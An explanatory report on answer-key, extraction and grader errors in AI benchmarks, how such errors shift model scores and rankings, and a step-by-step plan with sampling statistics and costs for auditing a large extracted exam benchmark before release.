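The most accurate of the 11 models, LayoutLMv3, found the fewest wrong labels. A model trained on faulty labels learns the faults if they follow a pattern. Of the pages that people moved out of the "letter" category, 84% were really memos, so a model could learn that such memos count as letters. The benchmark also contains copies of a placeholder page saying that an image is not available online, most of them labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach had trained on the original labels predicted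 "advertisement" for every such page in the test set.

These percentages probably don't carry over to question sets. Models that answer exam questions usually haven't been trained on the answer keys, and randomly misread digits follow no pattern that a model could learn. A model can still learn the errors if the benchmark was in its training data, or if an auditor trains a detector on the benchmark's own answers.

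### Judging the AI judges

An AI model can also read each question and decide whether it is sound. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions with their answer keys and some sample answers from other models. When o1 called a question invalid, it was right 98% of the time. But nearly all the invalid questions in this sample were grader errors on easy arithmetic, which a model can spot by comparing two numbers, so olympiad problems would be a much harder test.

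Approval rates are a poor way to choose a judge. Huang and colleagues began with a panel of three judges whose approval rates ranged from 36% to 99%. They replaced the panel after testing ten candidates on questions with planted defects, which were wrong answer keys, facts the source did not support, and malformed options. Every candidate that the team considered competent caught every planted defect. The candidates disagreed only on matters of taste, such as whether a question was interesting.

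The chosen judge then rejected 256 of 2,939 generated questions (8.7%). Its task was easier than judging exam questions, because it was given the passage from which another model had written each question and had to decide only whether the passage supported the key and whether exactly one option was right. The equivalent for an extracted benchmark would be to give the judge the page image. Testing with these three kinds of planted defects also doesn't show whether a judge would detect a lost exponent.

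A judge that rejects every question catches every planted defect, so a test with only defective questions can't show whether a judge rejects too much. The judge that approved 36% of the questions might have passed such a test easily, even though it probably rejected many good questions. To measure false alarms, the auditor also needs questions that experts have confirmed as sound.

### From a list of suspects to an error rate

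Combining several methods helps because they find different errors. Some errors are likely to escape all of them. The table shows what one would expect from the way each method works:

| Error | Strong models agree against the key | Weaker models do better | Copies of the question disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer grid shifted by one place | yes | yes | if a copy is in another paper |
| Lost exponent, models solve the question as shown | yes | only in multiple choice | no |
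| Lost exponent, models remember the original answer | no | no | no |
| Missing figure | rarely | sometimes | if the copies had different figures |
| Wrong key, question too hard for the models | no | no | if a copy has the right key |

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* corrects 106 of 1,082 questions, or 9.8%, after an audit of questions where one system confidently disagreed with the answer key. That figure isn't the benchmark's error rate, because the audit covered only suspect questions. In 26 cases the recorded answer was wrong. One gave the change in Amazon's return allowance as 60.3%, but the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62, so the answer should be −60.3%. Ten other questions were unanswerable because the benchmark had the wrong PDF under the right file name.

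The true error rate could be well above 9.8%. If the system made the same mistake as the key, or gave an unsure answer, nobody had a reason to check the question. The audit was also incomplete for counting and listing questions, which make up a third of the corrected set. According to the paper, only a uniform random audit would establish the error rate.

Checking a random sample of the questions that no method flagged, with the same weighting by group size as in a stratified spot check, would close most of this gap. For example, Yue and Vance had 69 flagged questions, but at least 51 of the other 5,337 had wrong keys, which reading only the flagged questions would have missed. A random sample of 300 from those 5,337 would contain about three of the 51 on average, and would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

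If a careful reviewer found three wrong keys in the 300, the estimate for all the unflagged questions would be 53, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 154. Adding the 63 confirmed errors gives an estimated total of 116, with a range of about 75 to 220. The range is wide, but it comes from reading 369 questions instead of 5,406. Reviewers look harder at questions they already suspect, so it's best to mix the flagged and unflagged questions and not tell reviewers which are which.

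A sample can underestimate the error rate if reviewers don't recognise some of the errors in it. Before reading all 400,000 pages, Larson and Leach's team had estimated the error rate of the RVL-CDIP training pages from a sample of 16,000. The sample gave 8.1%, and the full review found 9.0% by the same definition. Sampling error was only about 0.4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The team suggests that reviewers can recognise some errors only after seeing a whole category. For example, press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", and the reviewers had to read many pages of both before they noticed that most were under "presentation".

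## How much do the errors change scores and rankings?

Wrong answer keys lower nearly every model's score, but they often don't change the ranking. The ranking changes when some models match the wrong keys, or lose points to grader errors, more often than others do.

### The basic formula

Suppose a share *e* of a benchmark's keys is wrong, and a correct answer to any of those questions scores zero. A model that answers a share *a* of questions correctly then scores

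*a*(1 − *e*)

With *e* = 6%, a model that always answers correctly can score at most 94%. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 89.3%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84.6%. The gap between these two shrinks from 5 points to 4.7, but their order stays the same because both scores shrink by the same factor. If every model scores zero on the same 60 questions out of 1,000, the ranking is the same as the ranking on the other 940.

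In multiple choice, a model can match a wrong answer key by luck. If a model that doesn't know the answer picks one of the three wrong options at random, the stronger model gains 0.1 points and the weaker one 0.2. The gap is then 4.6 points, still close to the true one.

Memorisation can do much more. If the weaker model has learned all the wrong keys from its training data, it gets the full 6 points for them, scores 90.6% and overtakes the stronger model. More generally, a model that matches a share *m* of the wrong keys scores *a*(1 − *e*) + *me*. The weaker model overtakes if its *m* is higher than the stronger model's by more than the true gap times (1 − *e*)/*e*:

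| True gap between the models | 2% wrong keys | 6% wrong keys | 20% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | impossible | 78 points | 20 points |
| 3 points | impossible | 47 points | 12 points |
| 1 point | 49 points | 16 points | 4 points |
| 0.5 points | 25 points | 8 points | 2 points |

So a few wrong keys are very unlikely to reverse a 5-point gap but can easily reverse one of half a point.

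Models can learn a source error from any copy of the original exam. If the extraction introduced a wrong key, models can't learn it until the benchmark is online, so a new benchmark is safer in this respect. But garbled questions are a problem even in a new benchmark, because a model that remembers the original exam can still match the key, as with the divisor question that lost its exponent.

Grader errors can also lower some models' scores more than others', because models write their answers differently. If the grader rejects 6% of the correct answers from a model with 90% accuracy and 2% of those from a model with 88% accuracy, the models score 84.6% and 86.2%, and the less accurate model ranks higher.

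### Audits that left the ranking almost unchanged

*From Small to Large* compared twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, and had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 of the answer keys. The auditor saw only the question, the options and the key, and chose its own answer before judging the key. A second AI reviewer, with instructions to defend the key, then re-examined every flag. It upheld 125 of 136:

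| Group of questions | Audited | Flags upheld |
|---|---|---|
| The four best models disagree | 445 | 60 |
| All twelve models missed the question | 107 | 65 |
| Random draw from questions that all twelve solved | 60 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 flags were for wrong or outdated answer keys. The rest were for ambiguous or flawed questions and for questions with a second defensible answer.

Removing the 125 disputed questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the models' order unchanged, except that it broke a tie between DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both had scored 86.83%, and afterwards Flash had 89.87% and Pro 89.56%. These percentages imply that Pro had matched the answer key on 28 of the removed questions and Flash on 19. The 65 disputed questions that every model missed could not affect the order, since they lowered every model's score by the same 2.1 points.

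The 60 control questions are weaker evidence than a random sample of the benchmark would be. The team drew them from the 1,448 questions on which all twelve models agreed with the key, where wrong keys are least likely. Even among those 1,448, finding no errors in 60 questions only shows that the error rate is probably below 4.9%.

The audit also skipped about 1,080 questions on which the four best models agreed and at least one of the twelve models was marked wrong. These may include questions where the four best models answered correctly but the key was wrong and a weaker model matched the key. Such questions narrow the score gap between strong and weak models, so they are the most likely to affect the ranking.

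Removing suspect questions can also leave a comparison of methods largely unchanged. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of getting an answer after cutting a model's reasoning short. The better method led by 4.1 points on average over five multiple-choice benchmarks, and by 4.4 points without the 140 suspect questions, which were 6.4% of the total. The formula gives the same figure, since 4.1/(1 − 0.064) is about 4.4, though the match is partly luck if the methods got some of the suspect questions right. FrontierMath scores also rose after Epoch AI's corrections, while the rankings stayed similar.

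### Rankings that changed

Truong and colleagues report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after the questions were revised. The corrections came from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), which estimates that 5% of GSM8K questions have errors.

By the formula, a 5% error rate can't cause such a jump if all models fail the bad questions equally. Other models must have matched more of the faulty keys than DeepSeek-R1 did, or the grader must have rejected more of DeepSeek-R1's answers than of theirs. Both are plausible, because the GSM8K keys have been public for years and its graders have rejected answers such as "$7.00". The jump in rank may also come from a fairly small change in score. If ten models score between 95% and 97% on 1,000 questions, at most 20 questions separate the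 best from the worst.

According to *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, developers use benchmark scores to decide on funding and research, so flawed scores can lead them to invest in a weaker model or hold back a better one. The article also puts the share of invalid benchmarks at about one in twenty, but the 5% figure in the research it describes refers to questions in GSM8K.

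*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten popular test sets. In ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, human reviewers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images. Removing these errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 image classifiers.

The ranking was very different on the 1,428 images for which the reviewers had agreed on a new label. NASNet, a large model, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models had learned the patterns in the labelling mistakes and so reproduced them in the test.

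These images made up only 2.9% of the test set, too few to affect the overall ranking. To simulate a dataset with more errors, the researchers randomly removed correctly labelled images. When the mislabelled share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels, so anyone relying on them would have picked the wrong model.

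The ImageNet errors were also more common than the main analysis assumed. Experts found problems in 16% of a sample of images that the error-finding program had not flagged, which puts the total closer to 20%. The stable overall ranking was therefore measured on a test set with only some of its errors removed.

### Where a few bad questions matter most

**High scores.** The better a model is, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that comes from the benchmark. With 6% wrong keys that no model matches:

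| True accuracy | Score | Share of failures that are on questions with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65.8% | 18% |
| 90% | 84.6% | 39% |
| 95% | 89.3% | 56% |
| 99% | 93.1% | 86% |

The model with 95% true accuracy makes half as many mistakes as the one with 90%, but judging by their scores, it makes about 70% as many. A developer who reads the more accurate model's failures to decide what to improve will spend more than half of that time on questions it may have answered correctly.

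*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found that bad labels accounted for more than half of the remaining model failures on most of the older benchmarks it studied. The rest were real model mistakes, which became visible only after the questions were cleaned. These mistakes are easy to miss because scores often level off at 90% to 95%, and people then call the benchmark saturated and blame the remaining failures on bad labels.

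Wrong answer keys can change the score on a small subset much more than the overall score. About a third of the virology questions that reviewers checked in MMLU had wrong keys. If that share holds for all 166 virology questions, a perfect model would score only about 67% on virology but lose just 0.4 points on the whole benchmark. Errors that cluster by source can also make a model look worse at one subject or language than at another. Suppose a model solves 80% of olympiad problems in every language, and the keys are wrong for 1% of problems from booklets with a text layer and 10% of problems from scanned booklets. The model would score 79.2% on the first group and 72.0% on the second. If most of the Mongolian booklets are scans, readers may conclude that the model is bad at Mongolian.

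**Fixed thresholds.** When a decision depends on the score itself, an error matters even if it affects all models equally. Suppose a developer adds safeguards when a model scores 80% on a test of a dangerous skill. If 6% of the answer keys are wrong, a model needs a true accuracy of 85.1% to reach 80%. A model with a true accuracy of 84% scores 79.0% and gets no extra safeguards. Lowering the threshold to 75.2% would fix this, but only if the developer knows the error rate and the model's answers never match the wrong keys.

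Some flaws raise scores, which makes such a correction harder. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 programming tasks assembled automatically from code repositories. Experienced engineers judged 249 of the tasks (34.1%) broken. In one, the instructions asked for a single leading space but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. In others, the tests were so loose that an incomplete solution could pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the engineers' most common verdict. OpenAI says it uses benchmark results in deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework.

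If the other broken tasks, about a quarter of the set, rejected every correct solution, no model could score much above 75%. The best models score 80.3%, so they must be passing some of those tasks, perhaps by happening to choose the details that the tests require or by having seen the original code. A score of 80% on such a benchmark could be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the error rate alone.

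### Repairs that favour one model

Reviewing only the questions that one model got wrong can bias the corrected benchmark scores. In a constructed example, two equally good models, A and B, take a test of 1,000 questions, 100 of which have wrong keys. Each model answers 720 of the 900 sound questions correctly and matches 20 of the wrong keys, so both score 74%. Both models match the same four wrong keys.

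Reviewers then check questions and delete those with wrong keys. The result depends on which questions they check:

| Questions checked | Deleted | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| those A missed | 80 | 80.4% | 78.7% |
| those A or B missed | 96 | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| all | 100 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

If reviewers check only A's failures, A keeps the 20 points it got from wrong answer keys, but B loses 16 of its 20. A then seems 1.7 points better than B.

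In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this kind of selection on four of six physics benchmarks. To save time, the physicists reviewed only questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt in a separate run, and the team dropped the flawed ones. They also replaced the original graders with an AI grader. PHYBench's original grader had given no credit for the rope tension *P*/(3√6) because the key was √6*P*/18, which is equal. For CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, experts reviewed all 50 questions and repaired most of the flawed ones instead of dropping them.

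| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | GPT-5.6-Sol's failures | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | GPT-5.6-Sol's failures | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | GPT-5.6-Sol's failures | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.6-Sol's failures | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.6% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
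| CMT-Benchmark | all | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |

GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first on PHYBench and from second to first on UGPhysics. Most of the rise on PHYBench probably comes from the new grader, since 40 of the 56 failures the physicists reviewed were grader errors. GPT-5.6-Sol also leads Gemini there by only one answer, with 314 of 348 correct against 313. On CMT-Benchmark, where the reviewers' choice of questions couldn't favour any model, the ranking stayed the same.

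The effect of dropping questions is easiest to see in Humanity's Last Exam. Reviewers found flaws in 86 of the 98 physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and dropping them left 116 of the original 202. Deleting 86 questions on which a model scores zero raises a score of 47.3% to about 82%, even if no answer key or grade changes. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.25 to 3.0 points. If both models had scored zero on the deleted questions, the lead should have grown only to about 0.4 points. Chance may explain part of the extra increase, because the team reran the models for the corrected scores.

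Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after come from different sets of questions. They argue that the model had often answered deleted questions correctly despite the wrong reference answers, so they weren't just deleting questions it couldn't solve. That is a good defence of the high scores, but it doesn't make the comparison between models fair. Two reviewers read 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. The reviewers saw GPT-5.6-Sol's answer and an AI-written preliminary review before they decided. If they tended to side with the model in close cases, some hard but sound questions were deleted too.

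Selection may also explain part of the reversal that Northcutt and colleagues found in ImageNet. They used a ResNet-50 model to flag images that might be mislabeled, so the 1,428 corrected images are ones where ResNet-50's predictions favored a different label and people agreed with it. ResNet-18 ranked first on these images under the corrected labels and ResNet-50 ranked second, so models similar to ResNet-50 may have had an advantage. The corrections in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* could favor similar systems in the same way, since they started from cases where one system's confident answers differed from the key.

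Reviewing every model's failures is fairer, but it can still make all the scores too high. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) had an AI judge recheck answers that the original graders had marked wrong on benchmarks of questions about images. On one benchmark, ST-VQA, the judge accepted 28% to 48% of these answers, which raised the four models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. The rankings changed on only two benchmarks, and on each, two neighbouring models swapped places. No score could fall, because the judge never saw the answers that the graders had accepted. Checking a random sample of those would help estimate how many points the models got for matching a wrong answer key or because the grader accepted a wrong answer.

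## How should a large extracted benchmark be audited before release?

Few builders can pay experts to read 30,000 questions closely, but programs and AI models can check every one. Experts then only need to read the flagged questions and a random sample of the rest. The quickest checks come first, so that nobody spends time reviewing a question with an obvious defect, such as missing answer options. The random sample comes last, because it should reflect the set that people will use. Various teams have used the steps below, but few if any have used all of them on one benchmark.

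### Write down what counts as an error

Reviewers need a written definition of an error before they see any items. Otherwise they settle doubtful cases as they go, and the error rate depends on which reviewer read which items. Larson and Leach had to define all 16 document types before they could review the tobacco-lawsuit pages, because the original release didn't define them. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong by those definitions. Another team would define some types differently, especially letters and memos, which are mislabeled as each other more often than any other pair.

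For *XDomainBench* (2026), a set of science questions that combine several fields, reviewers filled in a fixed checklist with pass/fail entries. For an extracted benchmark, four questions cover most cases:

1. Does the item match the page it came from?
2. Does it include everything a solver needs?
3. Does it have exactly one correct answer?
4. Is that answer the key?

A "no" to any of the last three questions usually means a fatal error, but a "no" to the first may be harmless, so the reviewer also records how severe the mismatch is. Missing material needs its own question because at least 2,105 incomplete items remained in the finance exam set after two expert readings.

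### Link every item to its page

Each item should include the name of its PDF, the page numbers of the question and the official answer, and a checksum of the file. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so reviewers can use it to detect a different PDF saved under the same name. Without this information, a reviewer has to search for the source of every item, and nobody can trace where an error came from.

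Each item also needs its own identifier, because several items can share the same question text. Huang and colleagues score most models on a sample of the Taiwanese exam set, in which 247 items share 119 question texts, each item with its own options. A program that used the text as the identifier would have dropped 128 of those items.

Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, checked such links for 470 questions about venture-financing documents. A person had read each document, written the answer key and saved a quote as evidence, but the tested models saw only an excerpt. A program found the quote in the document for 416 items, failed to find it for five, and could not check 49. An audit with only "pass" and "fail" outcomes would have put those 49 in one of the two groups. For 34 items, the quote was outside the excerpt. That doesn't always make a question unanswerable, since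 17 of the 36 items that failed the audit had all the numbers needed to calculate the answer.

### Check the structure of every item

Simple programs can check that:

- the number of questions matches the number stated on the paper
- every question has text and the right number of different options
- the key is one of the options
- the LaTeX compiles
- every figure that a question mentions exists
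- no question appears twice

Auditors should remove an entire exam paper if the number of extracted questions is wrong, as was done for the Taiwanese set. If the program missed or added a question, it may also have split the neighbouring questions in the wrong place or swapped their answers.

The duplicate check should include any practice or training questions that come with the benchmark. In the older Taiwanese benchmark TMMLU+, Huang and colleagues found 136 of the 20,160 test questions word for word in parts of the dataset that developers may train on or use as examples. Larson and Leach found a copy or near-copy in the training data for 35.2% of the test pages in RVL-CDIP. They recommend checking for duplicates while building a dataset, when removing them is still easy.

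### Compare every item with its page

The structural checks miss a lost exponent or a shifted answer grid. A vision-language model can find these errors by comparing each item with images of its question page and answer page and listing every difference in digits, signs, exponents, option order and answer key. It should be a different model from the one that did the extraction. A second extraction with unrelated software, like Ovcharov's for the Ukrainian judges' exam, serves a similar purpose.

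The builder should first test the model on planted defects and on items known to be sound. People should then confirm each difference it reports before anyone changes the item.

### Have several models solve every item without the key

Several strong models from different companies should solve every item without seeing the answer key, because comparing items with the source pages can't reveal mistakes that the exam board printed. Items are suspect if the models agree on an answer that differs from the key, or if every model fails and no two give the same answer, which can be a sign of a missing figure.

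Experts then decide which of the flagged questions contain errors, because many don't. Before releasing *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of Islamic scholarship, its developers ran models on the questions and picked out 462 for experts to reread. The experts corrected 112 and left the other 350 (76%) unchanged.

Models should not write the corrections either. Alam kept them out of the labelling because a model-written key can contain the same errors as the answers it grades, and those errors would then be scored as correct. On seven items, his models agreed, or nearly agreed, on an answer that differed from the key. He read the source documents and found that all seven questions had two reasonable readings, so he dropped the questions and changed no keys. This raised the scores, because the models had been marked wrong on all seven.

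The experts should judge each item before they see the models' answers, and they should also review some unflagged items. Two experts can read each item independently, with a third to settle disagreements. *ATBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 records of AI agents' behaviour, used this process for every record after automatic filtering. The reviewers changed the main verdict, safe or unsafe, in only five records. The more detailed labels still needed human correction, and the team concluded that filtering alone was not enough.

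### Draw a random sample of the rest

The sample shows how many errors all the earlier checks missed, so it should contain only items that no check flagged. Errors cluster by exam paper, so it should include at most one item from each paper. Papers should be drawn with probability proportional to their number of unflagged items.

The builder should choose the sample and set the pass rule before anyone reads the items. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark of first-person videos, drew 756 of its 3,014 items before seeing any audit results, and published the random seed and a checksum of the sampled list. Three experts who had not worked on the original labels reviewed the items, and the team calculated the share of valid items before correcting any. Publishing the checksum before the review starts would prove that nobody swapped items later.

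How many items to read depends on the claim. Each of these plans gives a set with 1% bad items at most a 5% chance of passing:

| Reviewer sensitivity | Errors allowed | Items to read | Chance that a set with 0.1% bad items passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 80% | 0 | 373 | 74% |
| 100% | 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 80% | 1 | 592 | 92% |

Allowing one error requires more reading but rejects far fewer good sets. An item that the reviewers can't judge should count as an error here, since the builder can't vouch for it.

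Much smaller samples are common. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) adds distracting material to existing benchmarks, and three of the researchers independently checked 30 random cases for each benchmark and type of distraction. They did not see the AI reviewers' verdicts, which is good practice, but even if they found no errors in 30 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 9.5%.

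### Repair, then draw a new sample

If the set fails the audit, the errors in the sample can help auditors find others with the same cause. If that cause is a parser setting, correcting the setting fixes them all.

Once the builder has repaired the errors in a sample, that sample no longer shows how many errors remain in the rest of the benchmark. The next sample should come from the whole benchmark, including the repaired items, because repairs can introduce errors.

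*XDomainBench* had six PhD students inspect half of the dataset, where 0.4% of the samples were problematic, and then searched the other half for the same error patterns. This is efficient, but it can only find kinds of error that the first half contained. Reading a few hundred random items from the second half afterwards would have shown whether there were other kinds.

Every new sample also gives a bad set another chance to pass. A builder who wants to allow two rounds can limit the risk to 2.5% in each, which raises the sample from 592 items to 695.

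### The plan for 30,000 questions

In this hypothetical example, 30,000 items from 1,500 papers have passed the structural checks, and 900 of them (3%) are bad. The page comparison and the solving models flag 1,200 items, including 600 of the bad ones. Experts read all 1,200 and repair the 600 bad ones.

That leaves 300 bad items among the 28,800 unflagged ones, or slightly more than 1%. The builder picks 695 papers and draws one unflagged item from each. Reviewers who recognise 80% of the bad items will find about six on average, so the set fails. Suppose four of the six have lost an exponent and come from scanned papers from the same years. The builder extracts the scans from those years again, which repairs 250 items and leaves about 50 bad ones. A new sample of 695 then has a 76% chance of passing.

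If it passes, the builder can say that fewer than 1% of the items are bad, but not that only 50 are, because the test can't rule out almost 300 bad items.

The builder also has to measure the reviewers' 80% sensitivity, for example by mixing 50 planted defects into each sample. If the reviewers catch 40 of them, their sensitivity is probably between 67% and 89%. At 67%, the same result only supports a defect rate below 1.2%.

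The flagged share of 4% is a guess, but a plausible one. Twelve strong models unanimously contradicted 1.3% of the MMLU keys in Yue and Vance's study, and Ovcharov's two programs disagreed on 1.6% of the items. Hard olympiad problems would probably produce more flags because models get more of them wrong. With five minutes for an exam question and half an hour for an olympiad problem, as before, the reading time is:

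| Work | Items read | Exam questions | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 flagged items, two experts each | 2,400 | 200 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Two samples of 695, each with 50 planted defects | 1,490 | 124 hours | 745 hours |
| **Total** | **3,890** | **324 hours** | **1,945 hours** |
| For comparison: reading everything once | 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 15,000 hours |

KMMLU-Pro paid about $5 per question to have transcriptions of Korean licensing exams checked, the only applicable published price in this report. At that price, the plan costs about $19,000, compared with $150,000 for reading everything once. KMMLU-Pro's annotators did not check the answer keys, so a full check would cost more. The time estimate here may also be too low. If all 23 annotators worked eight-hour days, they spent about half an hour on each question, six times that estimate. For olympiad problems, at an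 assumed $50 an hour, the plan costs about $97,000, compared with $750,000 for reading everything.

### How audits go wrong

Audits depend on software that has bugs of its own. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the bugs in their audit of five safety benchmarks, which they ran with two small open models. They edited the questions and checked whether the scores changed. A harmless edit, such as relabelling the options, should not change the score, while an edit that changes the meaning usually should.

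One program was meant to relabel the answer options, but it wrote the new style into a data field that the scoring code never read. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, the models therefore always got the original question, and an unchanged score would have looked like proof that the benchmark was robust. The team had updated an older piece of code that also prepares the questions. In that code, only 0.2% and 1.8% of the edits had no effect, so checking it instead of the scoring code would have revealed almost no errors.

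The team introduced another bug while fixing the relabelling problem, when they rewrote the scorer for a benchmark of toxic statements. The new scorer compared the probabilities of two words but had access to only the model's 50 most likely words, and usually neither was among them. When neither was, it returned the same default verdict, so harmless edits seemed to have exactly zero effect. The team noticed only when they looked at the raw probabilities.

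Li and colleagues turned these lessons into six checks. One requires that fewer than 20% of the edits leave the question unchanged, measured on the text that the scorer actually uses. Another requires every fix to have a test that fails on the old code. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks were still only proposals. This is a single case study, so it shows that such bugs happen but not how common they are.

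An audit of an extracted benchmark can give misleading results if reviewers are shown the wrong material. Suppose an auditor plants defects in the database, such as changing 10⁵ to 105, but the reviewers' screen loads a saved copy of the original items. The reviewers will seem to miss every planted defect. If the "page image" is made from the extracted text instead of the PDF, every item will match its page, including items with extraction errors. The simplest safeguard is to look at exactly what the reviewer or checking program receives.

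Alam's audit had a bug like this. His program looked up documents by item number, but the files were stored under company names, so it never opened the documents for 150 of the 470 items and gave no warning. Another bug made the program reject eight items because their quotes had an ellipsis in the middle. He found both by examining the rejected items. He recommends testing every checking program on known good items before trusting the failures it reports. Testing on known bad items is just as necessary. The numbers of items that passed, failed and could not be checked should also add up to the total.

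Human reviewers can also weaken an audit. In the review of RVL-CDIP, the project lead rechecked every label that the annotators had called wrong or uncertain, but only a sample of those they had called correct. Larson and Leach therefore expect their estimate of the error rate to be too low.

### What to publish

A short statement can tell users most of what they need:

> For version 1.0.0, we audited a random sample of 695 items, one per paper, from the full list and found one fatal error. Reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted defects. We estimate that the error rate is below 1%, or below 1.2% if reviewer sensitivity was at the low end of its range. An earlier sample of 695 had six errors, and we repaired the set before drawing this one.

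Readers need to know about the failed sample because they can't otherwise tell whether a clean result came from the first attempt or the tenth. The builder should also release the random seed, the sampled items with the reviewers' verdicts, and the instructions they followed, so that others can repeat the review or disagree with it. The instructions matter most when two audits of the same benchmark produce different error rates.

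Withdrawn items should stay available in a list with the reason each was withdrawn, as in the Taiwanese exam set, so that users can recalculate old scores without them. The source PDFs and the extracted text are worth publishing too, or at least links to the PDFs if copyright prevents sharing the files. RVL-CDIP came as images without text, so every research team had to choose its own OCR software. Larson and Leach found that this choice alone changes a model's accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, far more than the gap between successive versions of a leading model.

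Each correction needs a new version number and a changelog entry. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluation bodies, recommends three-part numbers in which the first part changes for a major redesign, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes, so correcting one answer key turns version 1.0.0 into 1.0.1. Anyone publishing scores should state the version. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, also supports this practice.

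Scoring errors also belong in the changelog. Huang and colleagues had stated that they counted only answers inside a box marker, but until 14 October 2026 their public leaderboard also accepted answers that a program guessed from the surrounding text. This helped models that did not follow the required format. Correcting the error changed 185 of 215 published scores, 49 of them by more than ten points, and the team reported it in its paper.

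Li and colleagues suggest recording eight facts for each bug:

- an identifier and the type of bug
- when and how someone found it
- which results it affected
- what readers would have seen in the published numbers
- whether it was there from the start or came from a repair
- the fix and a test for it
- the main result before and after the fix
- whether any part of the problem remains

They consider the wrong number and the size of the change essential, because without them readers can't tell how far the bug misled anyone.

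### What conferences and official guidance require

In 2026, the datasets and evaluations track at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required a description of each new dataset in Croissant, a format that software can read. Authors had to describe the dataset's limitations, known biases, sources, processing steps and quality control, and give the agreement between annotators "where available". The required fields did not include an error rate.

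In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, the track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), warned that reviewers would see a flag on submissions with missing information. NeurIPS also gave reviewers an automatic report on whether the file was valid and the dataset accessible, and told them not to let it replace their own judgement. The mandatory checks for new datasets and benchmarks covered documentation, access, code and anonymity, but not whether the answers were right. NeurIPS required a small sample for inspection only if a dataset was larger than 4 GB, which is far more than the text of 30,000 exam questions takes up, and did not say that the sample had to be random.

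A builder could therefore meet these rules by writing that some OCR errors may remain. Adding an error rate would take little effort, since Croissant already has a place for quality control.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand "where possible", but its guidance covers choosing and running existing benchmarks, not building them. It is stricter about AI graders, and says evaluators should compare the graders' judgements with human ones on a representative sample. The same comparison would work for checking a benchmark's answer keys.

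In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a voluntary US draft guide, with a comment period until 31 March. Li and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act, which is binding, calls for documented evidence from evaluations, as do Chinese and American frameworks, but none of these prescribes a particular academic benchmark.

Documentation schemes depend on builders' goodwill too. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a widely used template from 2021, includes a question about known errors. A builder who has never looked for any can answer "none". *BetterBench* (2024) offers a checklist for benchmark developers. To have their benchmark listed on its website, they must accept that the checklist is "a minimum quality assurance" and not enough to make a good benchmark.

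Newer proposals address other gaps. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes "BenchmarkCards" that state what a benchmark assumes about real use, such as whether the AI's answer counts as the final medical decision. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines information on models' test runs with the benchmark's construction, sources, scoring and limitations, and describes its approach as permissive rather than prescriptive.

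None of these rules or schemes requires a measured error rate before a benchmark is released. Larson and Leach include an error rate, and the method used to measure it, in their requirements for a successor to RVL-CDIP.

### Reading everything, or publishing less

Reading every item is better than sampling for finding the individual bad items, but it still misses some. If one reviewer who catches 80% of bad items reads all 30,000 items, 180 of the 900 bad ones remain, and the work takes 2,500 hours even for exam questions. After their two-year review of RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach conclude that such audits can't be routine for most benchmarks. They also argue that checking quality during construction takes much less work than checking it after release.

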